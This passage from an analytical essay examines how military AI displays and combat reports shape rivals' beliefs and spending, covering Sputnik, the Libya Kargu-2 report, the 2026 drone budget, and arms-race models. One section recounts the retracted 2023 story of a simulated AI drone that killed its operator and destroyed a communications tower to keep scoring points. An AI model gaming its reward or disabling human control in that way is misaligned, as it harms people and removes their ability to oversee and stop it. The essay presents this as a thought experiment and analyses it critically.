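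Officials sometimes have good reason to dismiss the lessons of a foreign war, however. Ruzic calls Ukraine the world's fastest-adapting military AI system, but attributes this to conditions that no country at peace could reproduce, including public donations, engineers who work beside soldiers and a willingness to take risks for national survival. A NATO air force might also expect to destroy many enemy drone crews and factories early in a war, which Ukraine has not been able to do. But officials who want to avoid change can always find some difference between their own country and the one at war.

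Other observers accept that a war matters but learn the wrong lesson from it. Soviet tanks performed disappointingly in the Spanish Civil War, often because they advanced without enough infantry. Partly on that evidence, the Soviet Union made the disastrous decision to break up its large tank formations in 1939. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 persuaded Soviet leaders to start rebuilding them, but the work was far from finished when Germany invaded in 1941.

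This mistake is especially easy to make with AI because the most dramatic footage has often involved the least AI. A remotely piloted drone chasing a soldier looks like a machine making its own decisions. In Iran, software had a larger role in choosing targets, but it mostly processed data in headquarters, where outsiders never saw it. A legislator could easily credit AI for the drone footage and overlook its role in Iran. As in the Bayesian example, a battle is strong evidence of a leap in AI only if what happened in it would have been unlikely without one.

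Combat makes each advance more believable, but repetition also weakens the effect by making the next advance less surprising. By the time Zelensky announced the capture of a position by machines alone, videos of drones hunting soldiers had been circulating for years, and robots had already carried out assaults and taken prisoners. The April 2026 operation was still a first, but specialists who had followed the earlier ones could see it as normal progress.

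## Who decides what is shown, and how far can a display be believed?

Governments usually control how much other countries learn about their weapons. An army with much better drone software than its rivals could show it off, save it for a war, or hint that it has something better still. Foreign officials therefore see only part of what exists, and whoever selected that part may have wanted to hide a real advance or exaggerate a small one.

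### Why a state might hide its best weapons

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if the United States attacks, but tells nobody about it until an attack is under way. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long (2017) use the film to introduce a real dilemma. A secret weapon deters nobody, but some weapons, which they call "clandestine capabilities", stop working once the enemy knows about them. Unlike a tank, a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw may be useless after it is revealed, because the enemy can repair the flaw. A state could claim to have such a method without proving it, but its rival might not believe the claim.

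In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long argue that the choice depends largely on how unique the capability is (whether the state has other ways of doing the same job) and how well the adversary could respond. They expect a state to be most willing to reveal a capability that it could replace and that its adversary would struggle to counter, and to conceal one that is irreplaceable and easy to counter. They make no firm prediction about the cases in between.

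Green and Long give an example of each extreme. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called Canopy Wing in the early 1980s that could interfere with Soviet military command systems. It apparently never hinted at this to the Soviet Union, which could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily. But after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that the Soviet government was lying about the incident. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it expensive to change their procedures and encryption.

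In International Security's podcast interview *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long said the best time to reveal a capability is during a long peacetime competition, when doing so can influence what the adversary builds. Long said a state fighting a major war will use whatever it has, but was more doubtful about revealing a capability during a crisis, because the adversary could back down, fix the weakness and return two years later.

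### How the United States treated its submarine tracking

Green and Long test their theory on American efforts to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The US Navy was very good at this in the 1960s. American officials guarded the secret closely because the tracking gave unique warning of a possible attack and because they thought the Soviet Union could easily respond by building quieter submarines. A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, revealed the secret to the Soviets. The Soviet Union then developed longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home, where its own forces could protect them.

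By the 1980s, the United States had regained some of its advantage, and senior admirals discussed it openly in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that Soviet shipyards would have great difficulty building truly quiet submarines, even if Soviet designers knew what was wrong. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviet Union a "mountain" of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb.

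The case fits the theory well, because American openness increased when the Soviet Union's ability to respond appeared to decline. But it is only one case, and budget politics could also explain the openness. The navy was seeking money for a larger fleet in the 1980s, and admirals who describe their successes to Congress are also arguing for funding.

*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (David Allison and Stephen Herzog, 2020) responded to the theory by raising the danger that revealed technology will spread. This danger is separate from that of countermeasures, because a rival that cannot stop a weapon might still be able to copy it. So might a third country that the revelation was never meant to impress. Knowing that a technology is possible is sometimes enough for it to spread. Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb could work, which had been one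 of the Manhattan Project's most valuable secrets.

A state can reduce both dangers by revealing what a weapon achieves without revealing how. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could prove its missiles hit ships at a given distance while withholding the technical data. The United States apparently did something similar with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. Green and Long cite claims that the United States fed Soviet intelligence misleading details during the 1980s. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth.

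### Disclosure as a way to influence a rival's spending

Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, treats revelation as a tool of long-term competition. A government might want to frighten a rival into an expensive response as well as to deter it. Mahnken, who heads a Washington defence think tank, suggests five considerations for deciding what to reveal:

1. How important the rival thinks the capability is.
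2. How the rival's bureaucracy is likely to react.
3. How quickly the rival could counter it.
4. How much effort that would take.
5. How soon the state that reveals it could move on to something better.

The third and fourth resemble Green and Long's second variable. The fifth is especially relevant to software because a developer who expects a better version in a month loses little by showing the current one.

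A display can also lead a rival to prepare for the wrong threat. The Soviet Union took American programmes for fast, high-flying aircraft seriously early enough to develop two very expensive weapons in response, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile. But the United States never deployed most of those aircraft, and the bombers it did use flew low, where the Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping them.

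Mahnken doubts that governments can manage all this neatly. Scientists want to publish, programme managers want to advertise success to keep their funding, and security officers want to hide as much as possible. Only the most senior officials can weigh these interests, and they have political interests of their own. In August 1980, during a presidential election campaign, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth technology, partly to deflect criticism of the cancellation of the B-1 bomber. The announcement shocked the people running the stealth programme. The next administration waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117 stealth aircraft, which had been operational for five years. A foreign analyst who took either date as a sign of technical progress would have been misled.

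Many recent drone demonstrations come from companies that hope to sell the product. E.J. Herold, a former NATO official who also worked for IBM, told International Security that the profit motive creates tension over secrecy, but he thought most firms protect their clients' secrets because they want repeat business. A company's public demonstration is therefore probably fairly good evidence of what it has for sale, but poor evidence of what its government customers already use.

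### Revealing new technology during a crisis

Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), are more optimistic than Long about revealing a capability in a crisis. Their study for CSIS, the think tank that also published the explainer on Maven, uses a formal model in which an aggressor and a defender compete over something that neither will share. Each is unsure how strong the other is. War is costly, so a state that learns it has underestimated its opponent may decide to back down. The model produces three motives for revealing a secret capability:

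| Motive | When it applies | What the revelation is meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for force | One state is much stronger, but its rival doesn't realise it | Correct the rival's estimate without a fight or a large deployment |
| Reduce risk | The two are about equally strong, and the aggressor is gambling | Make the aggressor reconsider and gain time to negotiate |
| Compensate for setbacks | A state's forces have done badly in another war | Stop rivals from lowering their estimate of its strength |

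The first motive would apply if China revealed a new weapon during a confrontation with the much weaker Philippines, instead of sending more ships. The second motive could apply to the United States if China's leaders blockaded Taiwan because they feared losing power at home. Russia's poor performance in Ukraine gives it the third motive, so Jensen and colleagues expected Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States.

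In every case, the rival has to notice the display and believe it. Belief is a particular problem for the third motive, looking stronger after a defeat. If officials know that a state has this motive, they should expect a display whether or not the new weapon is any good. By the reasoning in the earlier Bayesian example, the display should therefore change few minds. Officials would do better to look for details that the state could not easily have faked.

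The model's conclusions rest on assumptions about rational states that may not hold in a real crisis. Mahnken thinks revealing a new weapon in a crisis is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict. Long's objection is partly compatible with the model, since Jensen and colleagues also say that a revelation mainly gains time. Their disagreement with Long is over whether the delay justifies revealing a capability that the state may never be able to hide again.

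### Why AI software is hard to display

Paul Scharre noted that software is much harder to assess from outside than a fleet of aircraft or tanks. Spectators at the military parade in Beijing in September 2025 could see China's new uncrewed aircraft but not the programs that would fly them.

Inspecting a display more closely may not help much. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of technology and arms control, examines how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely the technology is connected to the rest of a country's armed forces and economy. When military and civilian versions look alike, a state needs intrusive inspections to tell them apart. When a technology is closely connected to other systems, an inspection may expose those systems too. AI software has both problems. To prove that a program won a dogfight without help from a hidden pilot,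 a state might have to let foreigners examine its code and communications, which it would seldom want to do.

Software also changes quickly. If a drone wins because its opponent's navigation system has a flaw, the opponent may be able to fix the flaw within days of a demonstration. An advantage that comes from flying and coordinating better would last longer, but a spy could copy the program onto a memory stick, and an enemy might recover it from a crashed drone. Green and Long's two variables suggest how a government might treat different kinds of military AI:

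| | Easy to counter | Hard to counter |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | A program that exploits a flaw in a rival's drones: hide it | Swarm software far better than any other: could go either way |
| Several substitutes | One of several ways to avoid jamming: could go either way | A planning tool that speeds up work at headquarters: show it |

If this is right, officials will see many useful planning tools but very few of the programs that could decide a battle. The Maven presentation that Palantir streamed during the Iran war fits this pattern. The most important advances may stay hidden until a war.

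It follows that the absence of a striking demonstration is weak evidence that nobody could give one. Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance that a rival has made a leap in drone software. A rival with a real leap would display it in a given year 20% of the time, because it would usually prefer to keep the secret. A rival without one would stage an equally impressive display 10% of the time. If the year passes without a display, the probability becomes:

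P(leap | no display) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 9%

The official has learned almost nothing from a year of silence. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever states that make a leap in capability usually hide it.

Secrecy also leaves parts of the audience with different information. The public misses events that alarm intelligence analysts, and may be alarmed by a news story that the analysts know is wrong. Even officials with clearances may not know the same things, because governments restrict the most sensitive programmes to small groups. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many players are told only to trust that certain weapons exist and will work. One American organiser called these weapons "magic pixie dust". Jensen and colleagues write that intelligence officials tend to assume that more highly classified assessments are more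 accurate. An official could therefore give a poor report too much weight because it was secret.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The Homing Overlay Experiment was a demonstration that the US government planned to fake. The US Army ran four tests between February 1983 and June 1984 to show that an interceptor could destroy a nuclear warhead in flight by crashing into it. The first three interceptors missed. The fourth hit its target, which appeared to prove that a defence against long-range missiles was possible.

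The army had also prepared to deceive Soviet observers. It would put explosives on the target and detonate them if the interceptor passed close by, so that a miss would look like a hit. Mahnken writes that the aim was at first to keep the Soviet Union from learning how good the American technology was, and later to make it spend more on missile defences and on ways to defeat them.

The plan became a scandal in the United States nine years after the last test. In August 1993, the Los Angeles Times article *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* relayed a New York Times report in which project scientists said the successful test had been rigged. Former officials said Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had approved the deception programme. According to the report, the test was rigged partly to secure hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress.

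Members of Congress asked their audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) examined whether the interceptor and target had collided and whether the interceptor had used a hidden guidance system. It concluded that the deception plan had been in place for only the first two tests and had not affected their results, because the interceptors missed by too much for an explosion to look convincing. GAO found no evidence that the Defense Department had deceived Congress about the fourth test. Mahnken writes that the army was ready to use the explosives in all of the first three tests, but GAO's version is probably more reliable because GAO investigated the records directly.

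The fourth test was real, but it was easier than an attack would have been. The army had heated the target and turned it side-on, which more than doubled the infrared signal for the interceptor's sensors to find. GAO thought this was reasonable for an experiment, but the Defense Department had not told Congress about it. An official who knew only that the interceptor had hit could easily have overestimated how close the technology was to working in war.

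It is hard to say how much the experiment alarmed the Soviet Union. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled that Soviet leaders treated Reagan's announcement of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the wider programme nicknamed "Star Wars", as a real threat. But his account shows their view of SDI as a whole and their respect for American technology, and the faked explosion cannot have contributed to either because it never took place. The Pentagon ended the deception partly because discovery would have damaged that respect. The plan did more to weaken American legislators' trust in their own government's tests than to alarm the Soviet Union.

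### The Kargu-2 drone in Libya

In March 2021, a panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya described fighting from a year earlier, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli had attacked the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted them down. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone with four rotors. According to the panel, the systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

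The passage took up a few lines in a document of more than 500 pages, and few people noticed it for over two months. In late May, articles in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and *New Scientist* drew attention to it. News outlets around the world soon reported that a drone might have killed people autonomously for the first time.

The UN panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or describe a particular attack in which the drone chose its own target. It published evidence that the drone had been in Libya, but an operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand, and the wreckage would look the same either way. The chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, said in June 2021 that it could not attack a person unless an operator pressed a button. That denial is weak evidence too, because STM had previously advertised the drone's autonomous abilities and had good reason to avoid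 blame for an illegal killing.

Journalists, campaigners against autonomous weapons and some arms control researchers were the most visibly alarmed. Other specialists saw less reason for surprise. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that weapons of this general kind had been in use for years. To anyone who knew about Israel's Harpy, which targets radar transmitters, a machine that selected people would have been new, but the panel had left unclear whether this weapon had done so.

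No correction settled the matter, so both the uncertain account and the dramatic one have remained in circulation. Commentators were still citing Libya as a possible first autonomous attack in December 2021, when a UN conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The panel gave officials good reason to ask what such drones could do, but much less reason to believe that a machine had already decided to kill someone.

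### The 2023 story of a drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He described a simulation in which an AI drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator could forbid an attack. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised it for this, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to contact it.

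The society included the story in a conference summary on its website. The story spread widely on June 1, after journalists and social media users found it. Within about a day, an Air Force spokesperson said that no such simulation had taken place and that Hamilton's remarks had been taken out of context. Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

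The underlying concern is real, because a system that learns by maximising a score may find a way to raise it that its designers did not intend. But the story also assumes that the designers forgot to penalise attacks on their own side and that the simulation let the drone aim at its operator. The drone must also have been able to fire without permission, since killing the operator would otherwise have left nobody to approve its attacks. A thought experiment can show that these choices would be dangerous together, but it is not evidence that anyone made them.

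There is little sign that the story alarmed the defence professionals who first heard it. The public reacted much more strongly, partly because Hamilton's job made him sound like a witness. The quick correction reached many of the same outlets, but people kept retelling the original version. It is hard to connect any change in military policy to the story.

American officials could check the story by asking the Air Force. It was harder for a foreign analyst to check, because the Air Force might also have denied a real accident.

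## Why does alarm usually lead to more military investment?

Governments alarmed by a rival's new weapon have more often bought weapons of their own than agreed to limits. The United States did so after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and it proposed a very large increase in drone spending a few months after China paraded new drones in 2025. But many of the programmes that followed such displays had supporters, and sometimes detailed plans, beforehand.

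### Sputnik and the American response

Senior American officials had expected a Soviet satellite. In the summer of 1955, both countries announced that they would try to launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. In March 1957, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could launch one that year. In August, the Soviet government said it had tested a missile able to reach any part of the world.

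Sputnik, launched on October 4, 1957, was an 84-kilogram metal sphere that only circled the Earth and sent out radio beeps. Its rocket was more worrying, because a rocket powerful enough to put Sputnik into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Many people in the West had doubted the Soviet Union's announcement in August that it had tested an intercontinental missile, but now radio amateurs could pick up the satellite's signal for themselves.

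President Dwight Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite had not raised his apprehensions "one iota". He had reasons for calm that he could not share publicly. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the United States was well advanced in developing its own long-range missiles. One of his officials saw a benefit, because a Soviet satellite that flew over other countries made it harder for the Soviet Union to object when American spy satellites did the same.

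Congress and the press were much less calm, and events that autumn added to their alarm. In November, the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, which weighed about 500 kilograms and carried a dog. In December, the United States made its first attempt to launch a satellite, but the rocket rose about a metre, fell back and exploded on live television. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on why the country had fallen behind. Historians still disagree about how frightened ordinary Americans were in the first weeks, and about how much of the alarm came from politicians and newspapers.

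The government responded within a year:

- Congress approved about $1.3 billion in extra defence money, mainly for missiles, warning radars and bomber bases.
- The Pentagon created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, later renamed DARPA, in February 1958.
- Congress passed a law in July that created NASA, a civilian space agency.
- A reorganisation in August gave the defense secretary more control over the armed services and their research.
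- The National Defense Education Act of September provided roughly $1 billion for science, mathematics and foreign languages.

After Sputnik, total defence spending rose by only 8%, from about $45 billion in fiscal year 1957 to $49 billion in 1959, and part of that increase was inflation. In November 1957, a committee that Eisenhower had appointed before the launch recommended spending about $44 billion more over several years, much of it on fallout shelters. Eisenhower thought that spending on this scale would harm the economy and rejected most of it. During his presidency, Sputnik mainly affected institutions and which weapons received money.

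### The missile gap

Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviet Union had one powerful rocket, but very weak evidence about how many it could build. American officials nevertheless began to fear a "missile gap". In 1958, intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles within about two years, and 500 missiles one or two years later. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, usually gave higher estimates than the Army and Navy. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

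The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the real figure was probably lower. The new estimate came largely from photographs taken by Corona, a spy satellite programme that Eisenhower had approved in the months after Sputnik. Corona was itself an investment made in response to alarm, and it corrected an error that had helped to justify many other such investments.

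The United States kept building missiles after learning that the "missile gap" with the Soviet Union did not exist, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. Kennedy's administration had other reasons to buy them, including pressure from the Air Force and the wish to have missiles that could survive a first strike. A build-up may continue after the alarm that started it has passed, because the government already has factories, contracts and a plan.

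### From the Beijing parade to a $55 billion request

The closest equivalent for military AI is the parade in Beijing in September 2025, where China displayed drones designed to fly beside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon concluded its programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind China's. Officials then pressed American companies to work faster. In March 2026, Anduril began producing its Fury drone, which resembles some of the Chinese aircraft, near Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. A defence official described the early start as part of an effort to close the gap.

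This is the clearest public link between a display of military AI and an investment response, but the parade can explain little beyond the three months. The US Air Force had chosen Anduril to develop this kind of aircraft in April 2024, and Anduril had announced the Ohio factory in January 2025. Anduril also had a commercial reason to hurry because it was competing with another manufacturer for Air Force orders. As with Sputnik, the display was better evidence that the rival had built the hardware than of how much it could field or how well it worked.

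The Pentagon made a far larger proposal in April 2026, when it requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests drones and the software that coordinates them, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The request was about 240 times the $225.9 million DAWG had received the year before.

That comparison exaggerates the change. The Pentagon planned to spread most of the money over five years, as the budget analyst Todd Harrison pointed out in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. This works out at about $11 billion a year. DAWG was also a small part of the Pentagon's existing work on autonomy, for which it had requested more than $13 billion in the previous budget. The sum was still very large for an office that had barely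 existed a year earlier.

### What Congress did with the request

All but $1 billion of the DAWG money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said reconciliation funding suited fast-changing technology because the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to spend the money. Relying on it was also risky, because Congress might never pass a reconciliation bill.

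The gamble appears to have failed. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) reported in August that none of the spending bills in Congress relied on reconciliation. The House Appropriations Committee gave DAWG $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* included an additional $3 billion from the ordinary annual budget and spread the drone money across the armed services.

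| | Amount for DAWG | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for 2026 | $226 million | – |
| Pentagon request for 2027 | $54.6 billion | About 240 times |
| House bill | $1 billion | More than 4 times |
| Senate bill | An additional $3 billion | At least 13 times |

In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, senators objected to funding drones through one-off payments, because companies are more willing to invest in factories when they expect orders every year. They still thought drones were important, and complained that the armed forces were too slow to buy new technology and to learn from recent wars. They also noted that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defence money in it.

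By late November, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Congress still had to agree on final figures. Alarm in the Pentagon had led it to request a 240-fold increase in DAWG's budget. Congress shared much of that alarm, but both bills would provide only a small fraction of the requested money, though still enough to increase the budget several times over.

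### A new command for autonomous warfare

Some senators were keener on a new organisation. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robotic warfare command led by a four-star general, as Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Its bill would permit such a command but not require one.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. It would be a combatant command, which directs forces from all the armed services, and would have its own budget, purchasing powers and career paths. The team setting it up is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army, although France eventually won the Hundred Years' War. Hegseth compared cheap drones to the English longbow.

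On November 30, the project's leaders set deadlines of January 7, 2027, for choosing the first commander and October 1, 2027, for the command to begin initial operations. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but according to their memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law passes in time (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

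Hegseth also launched Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), its leaders are Elon Musk, the former politician Newt Gingrich and Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey. Turse argues in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (2026) that this lets weapons sellers plan purchases from which they could profit. A former Pentagon official told Turse to expect a financial fiasco from the new command. The critics may be right about the risk of waste, but the study isn't due until late January 2027 and the command has not bought anything yet.

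### Did the parade cause the spending?

The Pentagon was trying to buy large numbers of drones well before the parade. In August 2023, it launched the Replicator initiative to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years, mainly to offset China's advantage in numbers. According to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Replicator had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline, most of them Switchblade attack drones that cost about $100,000 each. DAWG then absorbed Replicator. The White House also issued an order on "American drone dominance" in June 2025, three months before the parade.

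Officials have mostly given other reasons for their urgency. In September 2026, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who runs DAWG, said he was worried by what he had seen in Ukraine and in the war with Iran. He feared that an enemy could use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’: DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill ‘momentum’* (2026). At a Senate hearing in May, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said the department's policy on autonomous weapons needed updating, citing lessons from Iran and the capabilities of adversaries, as The Cipher Brief reported in *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*.

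These statements fit the earlier argument that combat is more convincing than a display. But officials asking Congress for money choose the reasons most likely to persuade it, and a war in the news is more persuasive than a parade eight months earlier. The officials who described the alarm over the parade spoke anonymously, so it is hard to check how widespread that alarm was.

The parade most plausibly sped up a build-up that would have happened anyway. The Pentagon's draft budgets may provide better evidence. The armed services draft their budgets more than a year in advance, so a draft for 2027 probably existed in August 2025. If planned spending on autonomous aircraft jumped in the drafts written that autumn, the parade would be a likely cause. A jump only after the attack on Iran in February 2026 would suggest that the war mattered more.

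Sputnik also did not cause all the investment that followed it. Eisenhower had made intercontinental missiles a top priority in 1955, and they would have entered service without Sputnik. But Congress probably would not have created NASA in 1958 if the first satellite had been American.

### Why investment is an easy response

Officials can reasonably spend money on a threat that they think is probably not real. In the invented example of the rival's drone display, the official's belief in a leap rose from 10% to 18%. Suppose that an unprepared country would lose $200 billion if the leap were real, and that a $10 billion defence programme would prevent half of that loss. The programme's expected benefit is:

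- before the display: 0.10 × $100 billion = $10 billion
- after the display: 0.18 × $100 billion = $18 billion

The programme was barely worth its cost before the display and is clearly worth it afterwards, even though the official still believes there is an 82% chance that no leap has occurred. Personal incentives can strengthen the tendency to invest, because a surprise defeat would damage an official's career far more than an unnecessary radar would.

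The calculation leaves out how the rival will react. China may see the American programme as a threat and respond with its own, which would reduce or cancel the benefit. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It can occur even if both governments only want to defend themselves, because each has to judge the other's weapons without knowing its intentions.

Investment is also easier to carry out than restraint, because a government can order more drones by itself, whereas a limit on drones usually helps a country only if its rivals observe one too. The countries would have to negotiate the limit and find a way to check compliance, and checking is especially difficult for software.

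Many organisations also gain from a threat. An air force worried about a rival's missiles can ask for more of its own, and a company that sells autonomous aircraft will find customers more easily when officials fear falling behind. Their advocacy can be sincere, because people who have spent their careers on a weapon tend to believe in it and may notice evidence for their view sooner than evidence against it.

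Organisations can also resist the new technology. In 2016, the general in charge of the US Army's aviation centre warned that a bigger drone fleet would start to take money from crewed aircraft. Alarm may therefore be better at winning new money than at getting a service to give up what it already has.

Finally, spending plans are often ready when the shock arrives. On the evening that Sputnik went up, the incoming defence secretary, Neil McElroy, was visiting the army's rocket centre in Alabama, where the engineer Wernher von Braun told him that his team could launch a satellite in 60 days. The team had wanted to do so for years, but the government had given the job to another project. Von Braun's team got permission in November and put the first American satellite into orbit on January 31, 1958. Supporters of federal aid to education had also failed repeatedly before Sputnik let them present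 it as a defence measure.

The same thing happened with drones. DAWG took over an existing programme, Replicator, and senators had proposed a robotics command months before Hegseth announced one.

### Why a shared danger may not slow a race

The finance scholar David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that an alarming event will not slow a race for artificial general intelligence that is already under way, even if it reminds both sides how much they could lose. Tan's full model follows the value of the technology over time, but a simplified version shows the main idea.

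Two countries are deciding whether to deploy a powerful AI system first. V is the value of winning, p is the probability that the system works safely, and S is what the country that comes second still gets. If the system fails, each country suffers damage D, no matter who deployed it. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: pV − (1 − p)D

Follower: S − (1 − p)D

The advantage of going first is the difference between them:

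[pV − (1 − p)D] − [S − (1 − p)D] = pV − S

D, the size of the disaster, cancels out because each country would suffer the disaster whether it led or followed. It therefore gives neither country a reason to let the other go first.

Suppose V is 100, S is 0, p is 50% and D is 1,000. The leader can expect −450 and the follower −500, so leading is better by 50. If D rises to 10,000, the payoffs fall to −4,950 and −5,000, and leading is still better by 50. So if an event convinced both governments that a disaster would be ten times worse than they had thought, they would still act the same way.

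Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In the simplified version, the leader's expected payoff is negative whenever p is less than D/(V + D). A worse potential disaster makes this region larger. With V at 100, the payoff is negative for any p below 50% if D is 100, and below 91% if D is 1,000.

Two changes could shrink the suicide region. One is to give the second country a share of the prize, which would raise S and leave less reason to hurry. The other is liability, an additional cost that falls only on the country or company that deploys an unsafe system. Because the follower doesn't pay it, it doesn't cancel out. In the full model, the liability has to reach 2D, the damage to both players combined, to remove the region completely.

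#### How the result depends on its assumptions

The simplified model assumes that the rival will deploy whatever the other country does, that both suffer equally from a disaster, and that waiting does nothing to make one less likely. The last assumption is especially important. Suppose that when one country holds back, the other feels less pressure and tests its system more thoroughly, which raises the probability of safety from p to q. The advantage of racing then becomes:

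pV − S − (q − p)D

The formula includes D again. In the example, if q is 60% and D is 1,000, racing is worse than waiting by 50. So a small improvement in safety can outweigh the prize if the potential disaster is large enough.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025 with a model in which countries choose whether to race at all. If the expected cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it. The example above shows how this can be compatible with Tan's result. If neither country deploys, both get 0, and a country that deployed first would expect −450. But if one country is certain that the other is about to deploy, it prefers −450 to −500 and tries to deploy first.

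The two models therefore differ mainly in what each side believes the other will do. A government that displays a new AI weapon can change that belief, because it also shows its rivals that it is competing. Even if the display convinced them that the technology was dangerous, it could lead both sides to race when they would otherwise have waited.

Tan suggests that the model could also apply to autonomous weapons, but it fits drones less well than general AI. If a drone swarm malfunctions, most of the harm may fall on the side that launched it, so D is not fully shared. The country in second place is also unlikely to be left with nothing. Britain's rivals could build their own *Dreadnoughts*, and many armies now make cheap attack drones. The model is more relevant to systems whose failure could start a war between nuclear powers, since both sides would suffer whoever caused it.

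### Could investment prevent a war?

Luckey argues that an AI arms build-up could prevent major wars for the same reason that nuclear weapons did during the Cold War. He thinks that if each side knows what the other's machines can do, neither will want to fight them. Luckey founded the weapons maker Anduril and would profit from such a build-up, but many people with no financial stake also believe in deterrence. A country that ignored a rival's better drones might invite an attack or lose the war that followed.

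The argument is strongest for defences. The Senate bill includes an additional $2 billion for a joint task force against drones and $500 million for measures such as protecting bases. An aircraft shelter threatens nobody, so it gives a rival little reason to build new weapons. Marks's worry about cheap drones and expensive ships is also a good argument for cheaper interceptors, whatever one thinks about the future of AI.

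Jack Shanahan, who helped create Project Maven, fears that competition will push governments to field "untested, unsafe and unproven systems" because each suspects the other is hiding something. He told The New York Times that the race he had helped start kept him up at night. He wants governments to set clear limits before they lose control of the technology. In a RAND exercise that the newspaper described, an autonomous system operated by the United States and Japan answered a North Korean missile launch with an unexpected counterattack. RAND's analysts concluded that the systems' speed had led to unintended escalation. The scenario was imagined, so the exercise shows how such an accident could happen but not how likely it is.

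Luckey's argument depends on each side knowing what the other's machines can do. Nuclear tests made this fairly easy, but it is much harder with software. If neither side knows, both may prepare for the worst, as Shanahan fears, and one could wrongly decide that it would win.

Supporters of the two views could most easily agree on testing, since an unreliable weapon is also a poor deterrent. But in May 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its main weapons testing office by almost 74% and its budget by 80%. The cuts came before the Beijing parade, so alarm over the parade did not cause them, but they leave the Pentagon with fewer people to check the drones it wants to buy quickly.

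### Eight obstacles between money and weapons

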